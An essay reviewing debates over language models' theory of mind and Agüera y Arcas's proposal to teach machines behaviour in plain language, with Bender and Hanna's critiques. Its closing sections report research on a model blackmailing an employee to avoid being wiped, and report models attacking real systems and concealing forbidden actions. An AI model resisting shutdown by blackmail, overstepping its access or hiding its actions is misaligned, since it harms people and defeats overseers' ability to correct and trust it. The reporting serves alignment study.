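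Hofstadter's evidence is a set of absurd questions that he and his colleague David Bender put to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. It gave 13 October 2017 as the date of Egypt's second journey across the Golden Gate Bridge, and four as the number of parts a violin breaks into if a jelly bean falls on it. Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea. If he was right, GPT-3 lacked a very basic kind of self-knowledge, and so fell well short of the standard he and Agüera y Arcas share.

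However, GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it, and a serious question is usually followed by a serious answer. Sejnowski (2022), a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, repeated two of the questions in *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* and got similarly nonsensical answers. He then added a line to the prompt saying that nonsensical questions would get the reply "Nonsense". GPT-3 now rejected both questions, and still answered correctly that Barcelona hosted the 1992 Olympics. Another user mixed Hofstadter's questions with sensible ones, told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" to the absurd ones, and found that it reliably told them apart.

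The hint does make the task easier, because a model prompted to look for nonsense is more likely to reject a question. GPT-3 also rejected some reasonable questions. In one user's trial it dismissed a question about Warren Harding's great-grandparents, even though they existed. When Sejnowski widened his prompt to cover questions with no clear answer, GPT-3 called "How tall is an ant?" nonsense because ants vary in size. So GPT-3 could tell sense from nonsense better than Hofstadter thought, but it needed prompting and sometimes confused absurd questions with ones whose answers are unknown.

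A year later, Hofstadter publicly changed his mind about AI. In a 2023 interview, he said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals run in only one direction. He now found the human mind less mysterious than when he wrote his books, and feared that AI would become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He had already told Google engineers in 2014 that he was "terrified", at a meeting organised by Agüera y Arcas, according to Melanie Mitchell's 2019 book on AI.

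### Three interviewers and a mirror

Sejnowski compared the two Economist conversations with Lemoine's. Agüera y Arcas had seen social understanding, Hofstadter cluelessness, and Lemoine a person. Sejnowski suggested that each man's conversation reflected what he brought to it. Hofstadter began with nonsense and got nonsense back, while Lemoine began by assuming that LaMDA was sentient and got more and more evidence for it.

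Sejnowski called this a reverse Turing test because he thought the machine's answers reveal the intelligence and beliefs of the person asking, whereas in the usual test a person judges whether a machine can pass for human. He proposed checking the idea by having raters score the intelligence of both the interviewer and the model, to see whether the scores rise and fall together. Three interviews with two models are too few to show this.

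The idea that a language model mirrors its questioner fits the dandelion chat quite well, since Agüera y Arcas wrote the rivalry into the story and LaMDA repeated it in its replies. But a system that adapts to each questioner has to infer that person's expectations from a few lines of text, which is a modest form of modelling people. Sejnowski thought some of the replies would be hard to produce unless the models had learned to interpret human intentions.

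### The first controlled tests

Fixed questions reduce the interviewer's influence. In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 passed tests that psychologists give to children. In one, Sam finds a bag that is labelled "chocolate" but contains popcorn, and she can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe it held chocolate. GPT-4 later solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025).

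In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered the story so that Sam should no longer believe the label, but GPT-3.5's answers hardly changed.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" as Sam's belief |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
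| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

When GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, even a stray double space switched its answer from popcorn to chocolate.

Ullman argued that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes, just as failing at 7 × 18 shows that a pupil has only memorised 7 × 8. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story in small steps and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), stating such implications explicitly removes many of the errors. The errors may therefore come more from gaps in knowledge about transparent containers than from poor reasoning about beliefs, although reading minds well requires knowing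 what other people can see.

Street and colleagues tested how many levels of nested mental states models could follow. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with 20 true-or-false statements. Half the statements were about facts, and half were about what characters thought or felt, at orders two to six. The team tested five models and collected 29,259 responses from adults in Britain, each of whom judged a single statement.

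| Order | Flan-PaLM | GPT-4 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 79% | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 77% | 82% | 98% |
| 6 | 71% | 93% | 82% |
| All | 84% | 89% | 90% |

LaMDA answered "true" to everything and scored 50%. This result does not refute the Economist essay, although the essay's author was on the team that ran the test. The team tested a version with 35 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, not the 137-billion-parameter chatbot. That version also answered "true" to every factual statement, so it could not do true-or-false quizzes, and its score is weak evidence about its grasp of other minds.

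PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, scored only 59% after pre-training alone. Flan-PaLM, the same model fine-tuned on instructions, scored 84%. Fine-tuning probably made it easier to elicit what the model had already learned, because PaLM did just as badly on the plain facts. But fine-tuning may instead have added the ability to model people, which would count against the claim that prediction is enough.

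Street and colleagues reported that GPT-4 exceeded adults at sixth-order theory of mind (ToM), but they found no statistically significant difference there. The score comes from 14 statements, each tried under four conditions. Only at the fifth order did GPT-4 and people differ significantly, and people did better. The adult score is also based on the majority answer to each statement, which is usually more accurate than one adult's answer. In 2024 the team wrote that the best models had "a generalised capacity for ToM". In the journal version, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) dropped this from the abstract and warned that the results might not carry over to real conversations.

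High scores can mislead in other ways. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people, and Meta's LLaMA2 did better than the people at recognising faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that it scored well because it tended to assume the speaker didn't know a remark was offensive. GPT-4 struggled on the same test because it was too cautious to draw a conclusion, though it matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests.

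### What newer models can do

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that GPT-5 and Claude got every classic hidden-object question right, including those about what one character thinks another believes. They also wrote new stories, based on Ullman's changes, that could not have been in the training data, and the models passed most of these tests.

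For two of the changes, no model reliably gave the right answer. In one, somebody moves an object between transparent containers while its owner is out. In the other, the object sits on top of the containers instead of inside them. In both cases the owner can see the object when he returns, but Claude predicted that he would look where he had left it, and added, "This is a classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require a mental picture of the room. Claude's remark suggests a simpler explanation, that it matched the story to a well-known puzzle and gave the usual answer.

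A game gives models fewer well-known answers to rely on. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had pairs of models try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one plays a baker and the other a sailor, and the words are "oven", "anchor", "salt" and "time". If each knows the other's job, "salt" is the best choice because it suits both. If only the baker knows the other's job, both should choose "anchor", because the sailor has no reason to think of ovens. If neither knows the other's job, only the neutral "time" makes sense.

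Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's job. Most of the other 13 models coordinated only 20–30% of the time when just one player knew, often because they acted as if their partner knew it too. When neither player knew, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew.

Some evidence also comes from inside the models. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* describes a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small models as they read false-belief stories. The classifiers could separately identify what the main character believed and what was true. Theory of mind requires this distinction, though the classifiers alone cannot show that a model uses the information when it answers.

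*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) questioned whether earlier tests of deep nesting had measured it. Its example is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, anyone who knows where the cake is can answer. The researchers break such a question into Amy's belief, then what Amy thinks Ben believes, and so on down the chain. For each of the k beliefs, they find the latest event that settles it, s₁ to sₖ. The effective order is the number of different events, r = |{s₁, …, sₖ}|. In the shared-cake case r is 1, although the question names four people. Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark, had an effective order of four.

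They then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a separate event. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol fell from 92% at first order to 32.5% at fourth, and the average for four leading models fell from 73.5% to 20%. Street and colleagues count the test-taker as the first mind, so this fourth order corresponds roughly to their fifth. People scored about 9% on the two deepest orders, but the pilot was small and they could not reread the stories.

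The models did much better when they only recorded who had seen or heard what and a short program worked out the answer. On the narrative versions of the stories, average accuracy was 77% with this method, compared with 55% when the models reasoned step by step by themselves. The models therefore had more trouble combining the perspectives than reading them from the story.

The dandelion story is easy by this measure, regardless of how many minds Agüera y Arcas counted in LaMDA's reply. Lucy, Mateo and Ramesh are all present when Mateo crushes the flower, so LaMDA needed little beyond that shared event to explain why Ramesh was pleased.

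## The Medium essay on teaching machines to behave, and the podcast that criticised it

In his third essay, *Can Machines Learn How to Behave?*, Agüera y Arcas turns from what language models understand to how people can make them behave well. He proposes telling them in ordinary words what to do and what to avoid, then testing whether they comply. In a lecture that September, he compared the tests to professional qualifications and said that nobody should release a model that can't pass them reliably.

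Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the octopus thought experiment, and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the essay the first subject of a new show, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. They expected to finish it in an hour but needed three. They streamed the first episode, *Can Machines Learn To Behave?* Part 1 (Bender and Hanna, 2023), on 31 August 2022 and the second, *Can Machines Learn To Behave?* Part 2 (Bender and Hanna, 2022), on 6 September. They finished the essay in the third episode, on 23 September (Bender and Hanna, 2022). All three episodes concern this essay and not the one in The Economist, according to the episode list kept by DAIR, the research institute where Hanna works.

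This account of the essay relies on the lecture and on the passages that Bender and Hanna read aloud. Their comments are live, often angry reactions, and Hanna had only skimmed the text until the third episode.

### Why he wants rules in ordinary language

For decades, researchers often tried to build AI from explicit rules, such as "a bicycle has two wheels". The essay argues that this fails even for bicycles, which people still recognise after somebody adds an engine. People learn the category from examples and can't fully define it.

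Ethical rules have the same problem. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey a law that forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. People disagree about what "harm", "inaction" and even "human" mean, and in formal logic a small variation in a definition produces contradictions. Courts deal with this by using earlier cases to interpret laws. Agüera y Arcas concludes that we have "little choice other than to write ethical rules in natural language", and that a machine must therefore understand language to follow them. If it interprets a rule bizarrely, it has made a mistake, which people can identify by comparing its decision with those of "thoughtful human judges".

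Bender and Hanna asked who these judges would be. Bender pointed out that the paid raters used in practice are not necessarily the people best placed to know whether something has harmed somebody else. This is a good objection, because a company that judged insults by majority vote, as Google judged sensibleness, could discard the opinion of the one rater who belonged to the insulted group. Agüera y Arcas could correctly reply that computer code also contains somebody's judgement, and that the judgement is harder to see there, but this wouldn't help anyone choose the judges.

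He also suggests that self-driving cars may need to understand language so that people can tell them how to behave on the road. Bender replied that human drivers rely on much more than their driving lessons, including a wish not to hurt anyone. She meant this as a criticism, but it also explains why he would start with a model already trained on a lot of text about people and accidents. The wish is harder to supply, because a model can learn from text that crashes hurt people without acquiring any tendency to avoid them.

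### Mount Melbourne with words missing

To explain how a model could learn enough to interpret rules, Agüera y Arcas takes Wikipedia's description of Mount Melbourne, an ice-covered volcano in Antarctica, and removes one piece at a time.

| Missing text | What he thinks filling the blank tests |
|---|---|
| "Mount Melbourne" | Specialised knowledge of geography |
| "volcano" | Reading comprehension |
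| "cone" | General knowledge about the shape of volcanoes |
| "25 by 55" kilometres, with the miles in brackets | Converting units |

He argues that a model that can fill every sort of blank has had to learn a little of everything. LaMDA learned by predicting what comes next, though, so the kilometres would have come first and it would have had to produce the miles. His point still holds. Dividing 25 and 55 by 1.609 gives 15.5 and 34.2, which round to the 16 and 34 miles in the article.

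Bender rejected the whole list, arguing that the exercise is "always and only" a test of how word forms are distributed in text. She compared language to raindrops on a window, which linguists study and computer scientists look straight through.

Bender is right that the training checks only whether the model produced the expected text. But a maths exam also checks only marks on paper, and pupils can still pass it by doing the maths. Researchers can investigate how the model arrives at its answer by giving it unfamiliar distances to convert or by examining its internal workings, as they did with Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature. So far as Bender means that models learn only which words go together, her objection is empirical, and the later evidence is against it. So far as she means that word patterns can never amount to meaning, she is relying on the definition in her paper with Koller,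 and no experiment on a model would change her mind.

### The Turkish nurse

The essay's main example of telling a machine how to behave is a translation. Turkish doesn't mark gender, so "Hemşire elini ceketinin cebine koydu" can mean that the nurse put "her" hand in her coat pocket or "his" hand in his. Google's translation software used to choose "her" for nurses and "his" for doctors, until its engineers eventually made it offer both versions. Agüera y Arcas was proud of the fix but disturbed by how much work it took to solve what he considered a very minor ethical problem.

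He asked LaMDA not to make assumptions about the gender of any profession, and gave oil-rig workers and kindergarten teachers as examples. LaMDA still translated the sentence with "her". When he told it that it had assumed all nurses are female and asked it to try again, it produced "a nurse put his/her hand in his/her coat pocket".

In the lecture, he says he had to try several times before he "got a satisfactory answer" and warns that the method isn't reliable. He still finds it very promising that it worked at all.

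Even in the successful attempt, LaMDA broke the rule it had just received and complied only after Agüera y Arcas pointed out the mistake. An English speaker who couldn't read Turkish would have had no reason to object to "her". The correction also applied only to that conversation, whereas the engineers' laborious fix reached everyone who used the software. The exchange does show that LaMDA could use a complaint in plain English to correct a sentence, which earlier translation software could not do.

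Agüera y Arcas's larger argument is that engineers can't build a separate fix for every ethical problem, so it would help if they could state the principle once. Bender answered that most of the effort goes into talking to the people affected and finding out what goes wrong in each use, which is just as much work whether engineers then write English or code. Hanna objected to Agüera y Arcas describing gendered assumptions in language as a "small corner" of ethics, since feminist scholars have long treated gender as central to the subject. Bender's objection is partly empirical, because a company could measure where its time goes. Hanna's objection is about what matters, and Agüera y Arcas's argument doesn't depend on the remark she criticised.

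### The footnote on "veridical bias"

The essay calls the nurse translation an example of "veridical bias", meaning that it reflects the fact that more nurses are women than men. A footnote cites a paper by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan on the biases that software picks up from text. Bender checked the paper and found that it doesn't contain the phrase. She accused Agüera y Arcas of making up the term and attaching a footnote to it.

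She was right about the phrase. But she added that the paper doesn't call such a pattern a bias, and the sentence she read aloud suggests that it does. According to that sentence, language contains imprints of "our historic biases", and these may be neutral, problematic "or even simply veridical, reflecting the status quo". The natural reading is that "veridical" describes the biases. Agüera y Arcas coined a label for an idea in his source, and he should have said that the label was his own.

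The label can also mislead. The Turkish sentence is about one nurse, so "her" adds information that the sentence doesn't contain, even if most nurses are women. Bender accepted the more useful point behind the label, that people may reject a system's output even when it matches the statistics.

### Mutual modelling

Agüera y Arcas returns to Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA to argue that communication always involves "mutual modeling". In his account, Lemoine modelled LaMDA, LaMDA modelled Lemoine, and each modelled the other's model. Bender said that people do this when they talk, but that there was "no evidence at all" that language models do.

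This objection is empirical, and it was fair in September 2022. Agüera y Arcas told his lecture audience that he was running experiments with Robin Dunbar, and that LaMDA, like people, seemed to handle nested thoughts up to about the fourth order and then get worse. Their team's 2024 results for a smaller version of LaMDA did not support this. He now has better evidence from newer models, especially from Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance in the word-matching game. Bender's statement is no longer true of the best models, though nobody has shown that it was wrong about LaMDA.

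She also criticised a footnote's prediction that LaMDA's lack of long-term memory was "unlikely" to be a long-term obstacle, calling it a "citation to the future". In 2026 he acknowledged that models still lacked long-term memory.

### Whether a chatbot is a moral agent

Alison Gopnik has described language models as a "cultural technology", a way to access what other people have written, like a library or a search engine. Agüera y Arcas accepts that this may suit a model that has only been pre-trained. Once engineers fine-tune it and people start talking to it, he thinks it becomes an agent, because it now acts and can act rightly or wrongly. If its words have consequences, they can be morally wrong as well as mistaken. He therefore writes that "LaMDA can be said to have moral agency".

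Hanna was willing to call a machine an agent, citing the sociologist Bruno Latour, who counts technologies among the things that act in society. But she called the claim that machines have moral agency "patently false", because morality requires an intention and some thought about consequences.

They use "moral agent" in different senses. For Agüera y Arcas, a chatbot qualifies if people can judge what it does by moral standards. By that measure a dog that bites a child might qualify too, although few people would hold the dog morally responsible. Hanna's stricter sense is closer to ordinary usage, and it keeps the blame on the company. If LaMDA gave someone dangerous advice, calling it a moral agent might make it easier for Google to treat the advice as LaMDA's fault. Agüera y Arcas could reply that an employer can be responsible for what an employee does even though the employee is also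 a moral agent. But an employee, unlike LaMDA, can be punished or sued.

One part of Hanna's test, weighing consequences, can be observed. LaMDA showed little sign of it. Some later models write out several courses of action and who would be hurt by each, then choose one. This outwardly meets the requirement, but whether it amounts to intention depends on what else intention requires.

Agüera y Arcas doesn't think teaching machines to behave involves feelings. When an audience member at the lecture asked about emotions, he said he thought a model like LaMDA feels nothing, though he considered the question impossible to ask rigorously. He compared such a model to psychopaths who lack certain feelings but learn how other people will react. He wouldn't want to give machines emotional drives such as a craving for attention or an urge to dominate, and preferred to teach them good conduct from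 the start. The psychopath comparison raises a problem for his proposal, because a psychopath may know the rules and not care about them.

### Whether to build the machine at all

Bender's most basic complaint was that the essay is about how to make autonomous systems behave ethically, while the researchers she takes seriously first ask when, where and how to automate. She said that if a general-purpose system has more problems than its makers have time to fix, they can decide not to build it. Hanna asked what happens to "value alignment", the project of giving AI human values, if her own values lead her to want to throw the thing out of the window.

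This question concerns what people want and who gets to decide, so no experiment can answer it. Agüera y Arcas could say that both questions need answers, because once a company has built a chatbot, even people who opposed it would prefer that it behave well. He would also hold back models that fail their tests. But under his proposal, the developer makes that decision only after building the model, and people who never wanted it have no say.

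The same dispute arises over his hope that society will build a single model containing every kind of digital media, from every community and period, along with whale song and the chemical signals of fungi. Hanna called this colonialism. She said some Indigenous and Black communities keep certain knowledge from outsiders to protect themselves. Bender had complained earlier in the episode that people take democracy to mean shared access rather than shared governance. In the lecture, Agüera y Arcas proposes something close to shared governance, in which no company would own the model and everyone who contributed data would get something like a vote. This answers Bender's objection better than Hanna's, because it offers nothing to people who don't want to contribute.

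### The podcast's return in October 2023

A year later, the podcast returned to Agüera y Arcas over an article in which he and Peter Norvig said that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Bender and Hanna (2023), in *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, criticised a claim that grew out of the behaviour essay. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had listed "instructability" as one of five ways in which models were already general, because a user can describe a new task in words and the model will attempt it with few or no examples.

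Hanna found it disingenuous to say that a model learns a task from no examples, because it has already trained on an enormous amount of text, and any errors and biases in that text will affect the new task too. Bender said that many of the listed tasks were really one task, continuing a string of text, and that people did the rest by phrasing the question suitably and interpreting the answer. She also refused to propose a better test of general intelligence, because "the burden of proof lies with the people making the extraordinary claims".

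She was right about the burden of proof, and a few chosen dialogues don't meet it. Her claim that users do all the sense-making is weaker. When a model translates a sentence into a language the user can't read, the user isn't supplying the meaning.

### What happens when developers train models on written principles

By 2026 at least one large developer, Anthropic, was doing something close to what the essay proposed. It trains its model Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in ordinary English how the company wants Claude to behave. The notes to a later live episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, call Anthropic's claims about the "moral education" of chatbots "absurd".

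Both views can now be compared with measurements. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional situations that tempt a model to do wrong. In one, the model reads in company emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. An earlier Claude model sometimes responded with blackmail. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it did wrong in three such situations.

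| Extra training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The first set of examples showed the right action every time but helped only a little. To produce the better ones, the researchers added a short plain-English instruction telling the model, for example, to be open about its uncertainty and deeply opposed to deception. They then deleted the instruction and trained on the resulting answers. The advice examples did as well as the larger set with about 1/28 of the text, even though they show a person, not the AI, facing the dilemma.

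In his lecture, Agüera y Arcas showed a page from an old children's book, *How to Behave and Why*, and said that training a language model follows the same principle. Judging by these results, the "why" matters more than he suggested. He described fine-tuning mostly as people rating a model's answers, which teaches the model what to do without giving it reasons.

Training on text about principles also changed what models did. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on text about different written specifications. These results strongly support the idea that people can shape a machine's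 conduct with ordinary prose.

It doesn't support what he called "just asking for what you want" in the lecture. The advice examples worked because Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the original failures also gives Bender some support. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it like science fiction, with an AI that turns on people. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A critic could say that the researchers replaced one set of word patterns with a nicer one, though the difference would still matter to Kyle if the model could send emails.

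A model might also learn to recite its principles without acting on them, which is the psychopath problem again. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to resist blackmail more often, and took this as a sign that the models had partly absorbed it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models that had read the most could have improved at both for separate reasons. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

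The findings count most against the other half of his proposal, the qualifying exam. Training on situations that closely resembled the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on a separate, broader set of checks. A company that trains this way can end up with a model that passes the exam but is hardly any safer. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He works at the same company as Kutasov and was writing seven months later, so his judgement is a reason to be more cautious about the more hopeful results.

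Lindsey also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. He adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Someone who reads only a model's answers will therefore miss more of how it reached them. In response, Lindsey's team is studying the activity inside the model directly, a method Agüera y Arcas expected little from in 2022.
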